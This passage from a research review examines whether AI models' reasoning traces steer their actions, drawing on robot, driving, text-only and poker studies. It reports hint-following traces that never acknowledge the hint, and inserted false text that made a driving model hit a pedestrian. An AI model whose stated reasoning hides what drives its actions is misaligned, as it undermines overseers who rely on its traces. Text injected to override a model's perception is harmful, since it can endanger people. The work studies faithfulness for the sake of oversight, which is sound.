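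In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, a team from Berkeley, Stanford and the company Physical Intelligence separated the benefit of training on reasoning traces from the benefit of writing them before acting. They trained several versions of a robot model on the same demonstrations. One version wrote a plan, the current subtask, the locations of objects and the next movement before each action. Another learned from the same traces, but with the reasoning removed from a random share of the training examples, a technique called reasoning dropout. The team could then run this version without a trace, since its training had included such inputs. A third version first learned to write traces, then learned to act without them.

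The simulated results below are averages over three variants of LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, and each version made 13,500 attempts. The real-robot results come from 444 attempts in total.

| Version | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, then acts | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout, acts without reasoning | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Learns reasoning first, acts without it | 72.8% | 69.4% |
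| No reasoning in training or acting | 67.4% | 50.5% |

In simulation, almost all of the nine-point gain came from training. On the real robot, writing the reasoning before acting added another 17 points over the dropout version. Its 8-point advantage over the version that learned reasoning first is too small to distinguish from chance with so few attempts. So the estimated benefit of written reasoning on the same real-robot tasks depends on how the comparison model learned to act without it.

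The team suspects that 90 simulated tasks are few enough for a model to memorise the reasoning for each. The real-robot tasks were more varied, and the dropout version tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles when it ran without traces. When every object on the table was green, for example, the version that wrote its reasoning succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the dropout version and 17% for the version with no reasoning. But when the task was to move a vegetable to the left or right of another, the version that wrote its reasoning succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for both versions that had learned from traces but did not write them.

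In simulation, the team also replaced the model's reasoning with 100 to 300 meaningless filler tokens, and success fell to about 64%. The content of the traces evidently mattered, at least as something to learn from, and extra computation did not explain the benefit.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reached a similar view with far more data. Removing the reasoning traces from training lowered success from 86.9% to 70.8% on LIBERO-Plus and from 53.2% to 40.9% on VLABench, a harder benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. Neither the model trained with traces nor the one trained without them wrote any when it acted, so these gaps of 16 and 12 points measure only the benefit of traces in training.

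The same team found that a model that did write its reasoning before each action performed worse with more trace data. After training on four large datasets, its success on familiar VLABench tasks was 3.6 points lower than the 38.0% it achieved with none of them. The team attributes this to errors in a long trace carrying over into the action. If so, this model did depend on its trace, because errors in text it didn't use could not have affected the action. Mistakes in the automatically generated training traces could also have damaged the model directly, and the team reports signs of that too. On real robots, the final model succeeded on 55% of attempts and an older model that writes out its reasoning on 24%, but the two differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence about the effect of traces.

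*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) made the most tightly controlled comparison, training pairs of models on identical sequences of images, reasoning and actions. The movement module could read the reasoning the model had just written in one model of each pair, but a mask hid it in the other. The two performed equally well on all four benchmarks, three with robot arms and one with driving. Both kinds of model learned to write reasoning. On some tasks, the masked model succeeded up to 17.1 percentage points more often than a model trained without reasoning. Engineers have a strong incentive to drop the written reasoning, because producing it took 53% to 70% of the response time in the simpler robot tasks and in driving.

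For a supervisor, the masked model is a real case of the earlier invented example, since its trace cannot affect the current action. The exception is its memory, a written list of attempted subtasks that it keeps on tasks such as pressing a button a set number of times. Its later actions do depend on that list. Lu and colleagues let the model write each entry while the arm is already moving, so an entry can affect the next movement but not the current one.

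The equal scores don't show that the unmasked model ignores its trace. It may well use the text to reach a result that the masked model reaches in another way. A robot model called DeepThinkVLA illustrates the difference between reasoning that a model can do without and reasoning that it doesn't use. Its developers trained it first on example traces and then with rewards for completing tasks, and they considered the rewards essential (*DeepThinkVLA*, 2025). When the arm's response to commands was changed, the model trained on example traces alone lost 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by a model with no reasoning.

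Even after training with the rewards, the model succeeded about as often without its trace. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), Trinh, Akhtar and Azam switched the trace off while adding noise to the camera images. Success changed by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though they caution that the model's training had never included an empty trace. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) also measured movements and found that removing the trace changed 18.6% of them, so the text did affect what the arm did. A success rate can miss this effect because a robot can take a slightly different route to the same cup.

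### Commonsense, logic and mathematics

Text-only models show a similar split between tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of a model's performance with and without a trace. Traces raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the averages were 56.8 with traces and 56.1 without. In the paper's own tests of 14 models, traces added as much as 66.9 points on school mathematics problems and almost nothing on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, items with an equals sign in the question or the response accounted for as much as 95% of the gain.

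Most of the essay-scoring results in that collection showed no improvement with traces. In this respect the essay grader seems more like the driving model than the mathematics student. But the results measure average agreement with reference scores, which could stay the same even if traces changed many individual grades, some for the better and some for the worse.

These models mostly wrote traces because a prompt told them to. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, mainly on the kinds of question where Sprague and colleagues had found little benefit. Each model answered immediately, then wrote a trace and answered again. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases, reasoning models in 24%, and distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, in 65%.

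The table shows where those changes affected accuracy. It lists accuracy without and then with a trace for one 32-billion-parameter model of each type. The reading and logic questions come from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 (chat) | Qwen3 (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 87% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 19% → 86% |
| LSAT reading | 87% → 82% | 86% → 89% | 86% → 86% |
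| LSAT logic puzzles | 34% → 36% | 32% → 89% | 37% → 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 36% → 47% | 42% → 63% | 38% → 61% |

Qwen3's reasoning trace added nothing to its score on commonsense questions but added 57 points on logic puzzles. This fits the 2024 finding that traces help with symbolic work, since the puzzles require tracking several constraints at once. The chat model gained only two points on the same puzzles because its traces were not good enough to solve them. A removal test on that model alone would have wrongly suggested that the puzzles don't call for written reasoning. The same caution applies to driving, where a poor trace and an unnecessary one would produce the same scores.

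The distilled model's result on commonsense questions needs a different explanation. Without a trace, it scored 19%, about what guessing among five options would give, yet it scored 86% on law school reading questions under the same conditions. One of the commonsense questions asks where a revolving door might serve as a security measure, with "bank" among the options. The model is unlikely to have needed a chain of reasoning for that but not for a dense legal passage. More likely, forcing it to answer immediately sometimes disrupted it for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the question. If so, the 65% figure overstates how much distilled models rely on the content of their traces.

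Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the trace. It usually stayed flat for chat models, except on the science questions, and often jumped near the end for distilled models. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, it shifted clearly during the trace even when the model's final answer matched its initial one. Counting changed answers would miss these shifts.

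The team then planted hints in the prompts and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In QwQ-32B's traces on the science questions, the probability of the hinted answer was already high before the first step and stayed level, even when the trace gave the hint as the reason. In a small distilled model's traces on commonsense questions, the probability climbed step by step, but the traces never acknowledged the hint. Deleting the traces would probably have changed many of the distilled model's answers but very few of QwQ's, even though QwQ's traces were the ones that gave the real reason.

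## Experiments that rewrite the reasoning before the model acts

Rewriting a reasoning trace tests whether a model follows the trace's content, whereas removing it tests how well the model performs without one. Researchers rewrite the trace, leave the other inputs unchanged, and check whether the action changes to match. Song and colleagues' replaced-decision test was an experiment of this kind, and it barely changed their model's driving score.

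A changed path doesn't prove that the model responded to the meaning of the text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *VLADriveBench* with ORION, a driving model that answers three questions about the scene before it plans. They took a trace that had once made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the path predicted for the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words of the trace shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and replacing them with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 metres. When the inserted text described a pedestrian blocking the lane, ORION drove faster than usual, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

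If the team had tried only the first of these texts, it would probably have concluded that ORION follows its reasoning. Rewriting experiments therefore need controls. Researchers can reinsert the model's own trace to check that the insertion itself changes nothing. They can also insert a paraphrase and count only changes larger than the one it causes. Predicting the direction of the change also helps, since a text about a pedestrian should make a car slow down.

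### Four experiments on Alpamayo 1.5

Four groups have changed the traces of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5, and their results seem to conflict.

*CausalDriveBench* reports that rewriting Alpamayo's trace had no effect. The test used a single recorded scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light at an open junction. The researchers replaced the model's trace with five different ones. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another described a light that had turned red, requiring the car to brake at once. In the other three, the car was to speed through, turn left or turn right. A model that used its trace should have planned five visibly different paths. Alpamayo's paths were nearly identical, even when the researchers hid the images, the past motion or both. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that the movement module never uses the text.

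*When Reasoning Helps Action* changed the text more gently. A second model follows Alpamayo's trace as it is written and predicts, word by word, whether the finished trace will be correct, meaning that its claims match the images and the proposed manoeuvre suits the scene. When the prediction drops too low, the system raises the odds of the more promising words among Alpamayo's ten most likely next words. Alpamayo stays unchanged, and its movement module receives the finished trace as usual. According to an AI judge, this raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. With a different judge and a smaller sample, it rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. In one corrected trace, Alpamayo had been about to keep its distance from a stopped van that was actually in the next lane.

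The model then drove in closed loop through 888 simulated clips based on real drives. On 300 hard clips, in which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% (from 46 clips to 32), a relative drop of 30.4%. Across all 888 clips, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. These percentages imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose from about 98 to 104.

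Choosing clips on which a system did badly can also exaggerate a later improvement, because some of the bad luck won't recur. A comparison in the same study partly addresses this concern. Alpamayo wrote four complete traces and acted on the one that the second model rated highest. This left the collision rate on the hard clips unchanged at 15.3%, so a second try alone doesn't seem to explain the fall in collisions. But it cut the car's greatest distance from the human path from 67.3 to 61.7 metres, and word-by-word correction reduced that distance only slightly more, to 59.6 metres.

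Braking offers more direct evidence that the text mattered. On the hard clips, correction raised the number of statements about slowing or stopping from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The average loss of speed per statement therefore rose by about a quarter. The car may still have braked partly because of what its cameras showed, since the corrected text and the images usually agreed.

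Nguyen and colleagues removed that ambiguity by inserting false text. They placed Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty city street in CARLA, a driving simulator, and inserted a sentence telling it to stop for a car in its lane. The point it planned to reach in two seconds moved back by 0.39 metres on average. A sentence about a pedestrian moved that point back by 0.35 metres, and one telling the model to accelerate moved it forward by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own trace changed nothing. When the model drove in closed loop with the false sentence present at every step, the small changes added up. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the imaginary obstacle was 20 metres behind where it would have been without the false sentence.

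The text could even override a real hazard. The researchers put an obstacle on the road and inserted a sentence saying the way was clear. Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the inserted sentence, it had stopped every time. But when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false sentence had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the text can override a small or marginal object in the images but not a dominant one. They treat their effect sizes as upper limits, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and may recognise less in CARLA's artificial images.

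*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded real-world events, the kind of data the model was built for. For each event, the study measured the average distance between the original path and the path after an edit to the reasoning trace, then subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused. Reversing the decision in the trace moved the path by an extra 0.64 metres, negating it by 0.60, and replacing it with one from another scene by 0.48. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so the edits had 14% to 19% of that effect.

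Deleting the trace moved the path by only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Alpamayo can apparently plan roughly the same path without its trace, but a wrong trace still shifts the path.

| Study | New text | Scenes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalDriveBench* | Five invented traces | One recorded scene | Plotted paths, judged by eye | No visible change |
| *When Reasoning Helps Action* | Corrections while the model writes | 888 simulated clips, closed loop | Collisions, distance from human path | Fewer collisions on 300 hard clips |
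| Nguyen and colleagues | False commands to stop or accelerate | CARLA, open and closed loop | Distance travelled | Change in the stated direction |
| Manalu and colleagues | Altered decisions | 349 recorded events | Displacement beyond a paraphrase | 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras |

### Why the results differ

Differences in sensitivity probably explain part of the disagreement. A shift of 0.35 metres after two seconds is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long, and a single scene can't show an average effect. In closed loop, the same shift repeats many times and becomes obvious. The choice of scene also matters. A car already accelerating towards a green light at an open junction has strong evidence from its cameras and past motion that it should continue. On Nguyen and colleagues' account, text should have the least influence in such a scene.

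False text can't be the explanation, although it separates *CausalDriveBench* from the Stanford study. Nguyen and colleagues also inserted false text, and it worked.

None of these differences explains why the five paths stayed together after the researchers hid both the images and the past motion. A model that responds to text at all should respond most strongly when it has no other input to rely on. The inserted text may never have reached the movement module, or hiding so much of the input may have disrupted the module. Ruling out these possibilities would require a positive control, a text already known to change the path.

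A larger test in the same paper also fits poorly with a model that ignores language. The researchers added an imagined change to the prompt, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path in 1,000 cases. Alpamayo's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of them. It changed suitably in only 17%, so the model handled the imagined changes badly, but words in the prompt do seem to have affected many of its paths. (Some of the variation may be random, since the movement module starts from noise.)

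Together, the other three studies are good evidence that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace has some influence on its path. The influence is modest on familiar data. The null result is best read as a finding about one scene, and it may have been affected by a technical fault.

The kind of manoeuvre may matter as well. Nguyen and colleagues tested commands about speed, and the Stanford team's evidence of intended effects is also about braking. Steering looks different in the results from Manalu and colleagues, who picked out 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5's own, unedited trace described a move to the left or right. The path ended on that side in 71 of them, slightly fewer than expected by chance. If the trace has little to do with which side the car moves to, the "turn left" and "turn right" texts in *CausalDriveBench* would probably fail. However, the figure of 71 may understate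 the agreement, because many of Alpamayo's traces describe a slight nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right.

All of these edits also change a command and the reason for it together, so, as with the cup and the plate, the command alone may determine the action. Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence of this, since an imaginary pedestrian and an imaginary car had almost the same effect. This uncertainty makes it harder to apply the results to language agents, because a supervisor reads an agent's trace mainly for its reasons.

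### Matching words without following them

ORION's trace is an example of text that agrees with a model's actions even though the meaning of the text doesn't steer them. ORION's stated intentions about speed usually matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo 1.5's did, yet it responded to scrambled words as readily as to sensible ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model produces its text and its path independently from the same images.

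Part of the apparent disagreement between Alpamayo's traces and its driving came from timing. It tended to brake early and then creep along, while still writing in its traces that it should slow down. This shows up as a mismatch when the traces are compared with its speed.

Manalu and colleagues found a similar split in AutoVLA, another driving model. On one set of recorded scenes, its path ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 cases. But on both datasets they used, deleting the trace or replacing it with filler moved the path more than changing the decision in the trace. The path seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on which decision the text states.

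They also erased objects that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the images and ran the model again to get a new trace. In the cases they examined, which included 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5, the new trace no longer cited the erased object, so the traces were well grounded in this sense. But the path did not always change with the trace. In one example, Alpamayo's trace changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same.

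### DeepThinkVLA and the missing goal

Two studies of the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA have conflicting results. In one, the right reasoning trace made many previously failed tasks succeed, but in the other, better traces helped with almost none.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in the same tabletop scene. The scene always contains the stove, bowl, wine bottle and cabinet, so the camera image is compatible with all ten goals, and only language tells the robot which one to pursue. DeepThinkVLA receives the instruction, writes a reasoning trace, and makes ten small movements before writing a new trace.

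The researchers renamed the objects in the instruction, the trace, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In the most important condition, they gave the model a wrong instruction but inserted the trace it would have written from the correct instruction and the current image. They ran 600 attempts per condition.

| Instruction | Trace | Success at the original task |
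|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3% |

With the wrong instruction held fixed, the correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points. All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Changing the trace could not have had this effect if the trace had only repeated what the image already determined.

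But the trace did not fully replace the instruction. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. The wrong instruction may have influenced the movements directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted the model's behavior. The study can't separate these explanations. It also didn't include a test with no trace, so it can't show how much of the rescue came from supplying a correct trace and how much from removing a wrong one.

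A smaller concern is that the insertion method accidentally doubled the markers around the trace. When the researchers reinserted the model's own trace at one moment of one task, the first movement changed by up to about a quarter of its largest component. They didn't measure whether the doubling affected success. Still, the doubled markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why success shifted towards the task named only in the inserted trace.

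*When Reasoning Helps Action* applied its word-by-word correction to the same model. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet in 1,509 attempts at LIBERO-Plus tasks, the success rate fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections changed the outcome of 145 attempts, 68 from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

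The gripper often did not do what the text described. Most traces included a plan to grasp or release something. Without correction, the fingers moved as planned in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. With correction, they moved as planned in 14.0% and the opposite way in 10.4%. Timing may explain some of the inaction, since an arm can spend ten small movements getting closer to an object after the plan to grasp it appears in the trace. Timing does not explain releases as easily. When the plan in an uncorrected trace was to open the gripper, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

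The Stanford team also replaced whole traces in 100 attempts. The success rate was 86% with the model's own traces, 89% with correct ones, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no trace. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out effects of up to about ten points. The gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited traces, but relevant edits changed them no more reliably than gibberish did. The ORION result was similar, in that the text affected the action but its meaning didn't determine what the action was.

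### What the other inputs already supply

The two DeepThinkVLA results are compatible, given the information the model had without its trace. In the Stanford experiments, the instruction correctly named the object, and one of the model's cameras, mounted on the robot's wrist, showed the gripper. Correcting a sentence about the grasp therefore added information that the movement module could probably get from the image. Corrections to claims about which object was which might have mattered more, but 94.4% of those claims were already correct. In the rescue condition, the instruction was wrong and the image fitted every goal, so the inserted trace was the only input that still named the right one.

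Trinh and colleagues found the same pattern across the four main sets of LIBERO tasks. Renaming the objects in the trace, with a correct instruction, lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal in an earlier round of tests. Success fell by 6.2 points on a set where language specifies which of two identical bowls is meant, by 4.7 points on a set of longer tasks, where the scene largely shows what to do, and by 3.2 points on a set where every task is to put an object in a basket.

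The necessity argument roughly predicts this, except that the trace here supplies missing information, like the note about the cup in the closed drawer, instead of a long calculation. The argument does not predict the 20.8 points that DeepThinkVLA lost on LIBERO-Goal when the instruction was right and the trace was wrong. The model didn't need the trace there but still sometimes followed it. In five recorded attempts to turn on the stove, the robot failed twice, both times when the trace named cream cheese and the robot went for the cream cheese on the table. It succeeded the three times the trace named things that weren't in the scene, such as a basket. Five attempts are too few to establish a rule, but Alpamayo 1.5 also changed very little after a deletion and clearly after a reversal, which suggests that a model may be misled by a trace it doesn't need.

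The studies do not agree on every detail, and the size of the effect of misnaming objects remains uncertain. If the Stanford team's 100 attempts were spread evenly over the four sets, Trinh and colleagues' figures would imply a loss of about 8 points. The Stanford team measured a gain of 1 point, with a margin of error that extends down to a loss of only 5 points. The two tests did differ, since the Stanford team edited only the traces that contained a relevant claim, and LIBERO-Plus varies the lighting, textures and surrounding clutter.

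Other robotics work addresses the weak link between plan and movement differently. In *Do What You Say*, Wu and colleagues leave the written plan unchanged, generate several candidate actions and choose the one that follows the plan best. This can make reasoning and action more consistent, but it doesn't test whether the model causally relies on the plan. The Fast ECoT paper, which presents a way to speed up a robot's written reasoning, uses an early-stopping measure that checks whether the action is already settled before the trace ends, as Lanham and colleagues' truncation test does. This can identify text that the model doesn't need, but it can't show whether the model would have followed that text if it had been wrong.

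### Editing the traces of text-only models

A text-only model can answer from the question without relying on its reasoning trace, much as a model with a camera can act on what the camera shows. For example, if one phrase in a film review reveals the writer's opinion, the model can classify the review from that phrase alone.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, edited the written reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks, including film reviews, school mathematics, news topics and medical exam questions. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how often the answer changed, which they call step necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone to test whether that sentence was enough to recover the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 0.1% of deletions on film reviews and 8.8% on mathematics. For the larger of two DeepSeek-R1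 models, the figures were 36% and 93%.

The DeepSeek-R1 figures fit the necessity argument, since mathematics problems often need several dependent steps and film reviews usually don't. But the pattern doesn't hold for Claude Opus 4.6, which was less sensitive on mathematics (4.8%) than on film reviews (14.8%), perhaps because school mathematics is easy for it.

A trace can be useful as a whole even if deletions rarely change the answer. Kimi-K2.5, a large Chinese model, changed its mathematics answers after only 1.4% of deletions, yet its accuracy was 94 points higher with a trace than without. If several sentences contain the same information, deleting any one of them makes no difference. With GPT-5.4, a single sentence was enough to recover the answer to a film review 98% of the time.

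Some of the most dramatic results need caution. For OpenAI's o4-mini, deleting a sentence changed the answer 88% of the time on film reviews, and Basu and Chakraborty present this as the clearest case of genuine reasoning. But a single sentence recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time, when guessing between positive and negative would recover it about half the time. Most likely, the model often gave no usable answer when it received an edited trace, and the test counted this as a change. The same doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5's accuracy without a trace, which was as low as 0% on film reviews.

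Basu and Chakraborty also shuffled the sentences of each trace, which can serve as a control like the paraphrases in the driving studies, since sentence order should hardly matter for a film review. Shuffling changed o4-mini's answers 91% of the time, slightly more often than deleting a sentence did. For MiniMax-M2.5, shuffling changed 38% of answers and deletion changed 37%. If we subtract the effect of a change that keeps all the content, as Manalu and colleagues do, no effect of deletion remains that could show sensitivity to meaning on this task.

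In a more useful experiment, Basu and Chakraborty varied how much the question revealed about the answer. They wrote four sets of 100 artificial problems. Some problems used reviews with a single clue to the writer's opinion, while others used reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The table shows how often deleting a sentence from the reasoning trace changed the answer.

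| Problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Conflicting clues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

In three of the four models, conflicting clues made the answer depend more on individual sentences. MiniMax-M2.5 changed its answer almost every time in both cases, which again looks like a problem with unusual input. Basu and Chakraborty say conflicting clues produced the highest sensitivity in the other three models, but GPT-OSS-120B was more sensitive on arithmetic and on problems with several features than on conflicting clues.

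This is the closest text-only parallel to the robot results. When one clue settles the answer, deleting a sentence has little effect, just as correcting a claim about the gripper did. When the clues conflict, deleting the sentence about the story leaves reasoning about terrible acting, and the answer tends to follow that remaining text. The effect is much smaller than the gain in task success on LIBERO-Goal, though that gain isn't directly comparable to a rate of changed answers.

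In other text-only experiments, too, a step's influence depended on the problem and on the step's position in the trace. Trinh and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues forced a wrong intermediate step into traces on tasks that a model could not solve without writing out its reasoning, and the final answer followed the error. According to Basu and Chakraborty's review of related work, Ye and colleagues corrupted steps at different points and found that their influence vanished after about 70% to 85% of the trace. An edit near the end of a long trace may therefore have no effect even if the model relied on earlier steps. In the driving studies, researchers mostly edit a short trace or the decision at its end. The same edit could give a different result in a text agent that settled on its decision much earlier in its trace.

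Basu and Chakraborty's natural tasks all have known answers, so they don't include unverifiable ones such as essay grading. Their artificial problems still allow a prediction about it. An essay often has a strong argument and weak sentences, or the reverse, and the grade depends on how the grader weighs the two. Such an essay is more like the reviews with conflicting clues than those with a single clue, so rewriting an essay grader's trace might change the score more often than the film-review figures suggest. To test this, a researcher could reverse the trace's verdict on the argument, paraphrase it as a control, and compare how far the score moves.

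## Poker and chess, where each stated step has a reference

Card and board games let researchers check both the action a text-only model takes and what it writes about the situation. The model reads a description of the cards or board and replies with a move in text, so no camera or movement module comes between the reasoning and the action. A poker program can estimate a hand's chance of winning, and a chess engine can list the legal moves and rate them. Basu and Chakraborty's film reviews, by contrast, had a reference only for the final answer.

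### From reasoning to decision to action

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) put language models in all four seats of a simulated Texas Hold'em table. For every decision to fold, check, call or raise, the simulator computed a reference action from the hand's equity and the pot odds. Equity is the hand's chance of winning, which the simulator estimated from 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the amount to call divided by the size of the pot after the call. Roughly, the reference is to fold when equity is below the pot odds, call when the two are within 0.05 of each other, and raise otherwise. Wang used this rule of thumb because exact optimal play is too hard to compute for several players.

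Wang tested whether the stated decision follows from the written reasoning, and whether the action matches the stated decision. These are the coherence and consistency questions from the cup-and-plate example. Wang never edited a trace, so the study doesn't test causal reliance, although its title and text use the word "faithfulness".

Decisions and actions matched almost perfectly, but only under one measure. Wang prompted the model to write a tagged line, such as "DECISION: call", and then give its action in a machine-readable format. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the action differed from the tagged decision in 0.7% of cases. Wang also tried a simple parser that ignored the tag and searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". With that parser, Haiku's mismatch rate was 26.4%.

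| Model | Contradictions, parser reading prose | Contradictions, tagged decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (parser found a decision in 51% of responses) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable responses | 1.4% (62%) |

The parser failed because models mention options they later reject. A sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" names two actions, and the parser took the last phrase it recognised, which was often the wrong one.

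Haiku's two figures cover different sets of decisions. Their margins of error imply about 195 decisions for the parser and about 1,900 for the tag. The larger number matches a separate run, in which Haiku filled in labelled lines instead of reasoning freely. The comparison is cleaner for Flash-Lite because both of its figures seem to come from the same run. Its rate still fell by a factor of twelve.

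To find the parsing error, Wang needed only a decision in a form that a program could read without guessing, and no knowledge of poker. The same precaution would work for an essay grader, which could end its trace with "SCORE: 6".

The tagged format also makes consistency easy, because the model only has to repeat a word it has just written. In DeepThinkVLA, a separate process had to turn the text into motion, and the gripper rarely moved as planned. A language agent that acts by writing a command is more like the poker player, so mismatch rates from robots probably overstate how often such an agent will depart from its stated decision.

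An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reported a "knowing-doing gap" between models' reasoning and their actions. An AI judge scored 20 traces per model for agreement between the two. On a scale from 0 to 2, the averages ranged from 1.53 for the smallest model to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Wang argues that the gap lies in deriving the decision, not in carrying it out. That may be true of the models Wang tested, but in one of the earlier study's examples, a model with three billion parameters reasoned that folding was best and then raised. Failing to carry out a decision may be a problem mostly for smaller models.

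### The hand with 42% equity

To examine how models reach their decisions, Wang had them write four labelled lines giving their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The pot odds could be 0.167 if the pot held 50 chips and calling required 10 more, since 10 divided by 60 is 0.167. A 42% chance of winning 60 chips is worth 25.2 chips, which is more than the 10 required, so calling would be profitable if no more betting followed.

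The rule on Haiku's third line requires a raise when equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05. The equity here is 0.42, well above the threshold of 0.217, and the reference action was also to raise. Haiku called instead, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Wang describes this as an invalid inference from the agent's own premises. But the prompt had dictated the rule word for word, so Haiku's copying it is weak evidence that Haiku used it. The rule is also crude because it ignores who would call a raise, which partly determines whether the raise is profitable. If only one opponent called, Haiku would get back an average of 0.84 chips (42% of two chips) for each extra chip it put in. Haiku may have copied the required line and decided on other grounds.

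Haiku's decisions matched the reference 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted 653 of its mismatches by cause, along with 466 from the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Cause of the mismatch | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicts the written rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline hand | 28.8% | 40.1% |

According to Wang, these results hold even if the reference is a poor guide to poker, because the check compares the model's own lines with one another. That is true of a single contradiction, such as the one in the logged hand, but the percentages depend on the reference because Wang sorted only decisions that departed from it and used simulated equity to identify the bad estimates.

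The two models' labelled lines may not be comparable either. DeepSeek-Reasoner first writes a long trace in a separate field, so its four lines may summarize a decision it has already made. Haiku's lines seem to be most of the reasoning it wrote. If so, the gap between 33.4% and 8.4% partly reflects when each model wrote its lines.

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications of the rule, 99.5% were risk-averse, meaning that the rule called for a raise and Haiku called, checked or folded. Wang reasons that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions. This argument holds only if the rule called for caution reasonably often, because every possible error is a cautious one when the rule calls for a raise. Wang doesn't report how often the rule called for caution. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, and the rule as written requires a raise with any hand that has more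 than a 5% chance of winning, so an ordinary check with such a hand would count as a risk-averse error. The rule itself therefore probably explains part of the 99.5% figure.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of Haiku's abilities. Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and to raise even with a weak-looking hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. So Haiku could often make the comparison when the prompt explicitly required it. Wang concludes that hedging language such as "marginal strength" had been overriding the rule. In the logged hand, however, that phrase comes after the decision line. Because a model writes its text in order, the phrase can't have produced the decision.

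Putting a rule in the prompt without asking for labelled lines did not reliably help. Haiku matched the reference 54.6% of the time with the rule, 53.1% with a minimal prompt and 61.0% when it reasoned step by step. This is a weak test because the rule allowed the model to "call or raise" with a good hand, while the reference accepted only one of the two. The prompt with the rule also ruled out written reasoning.

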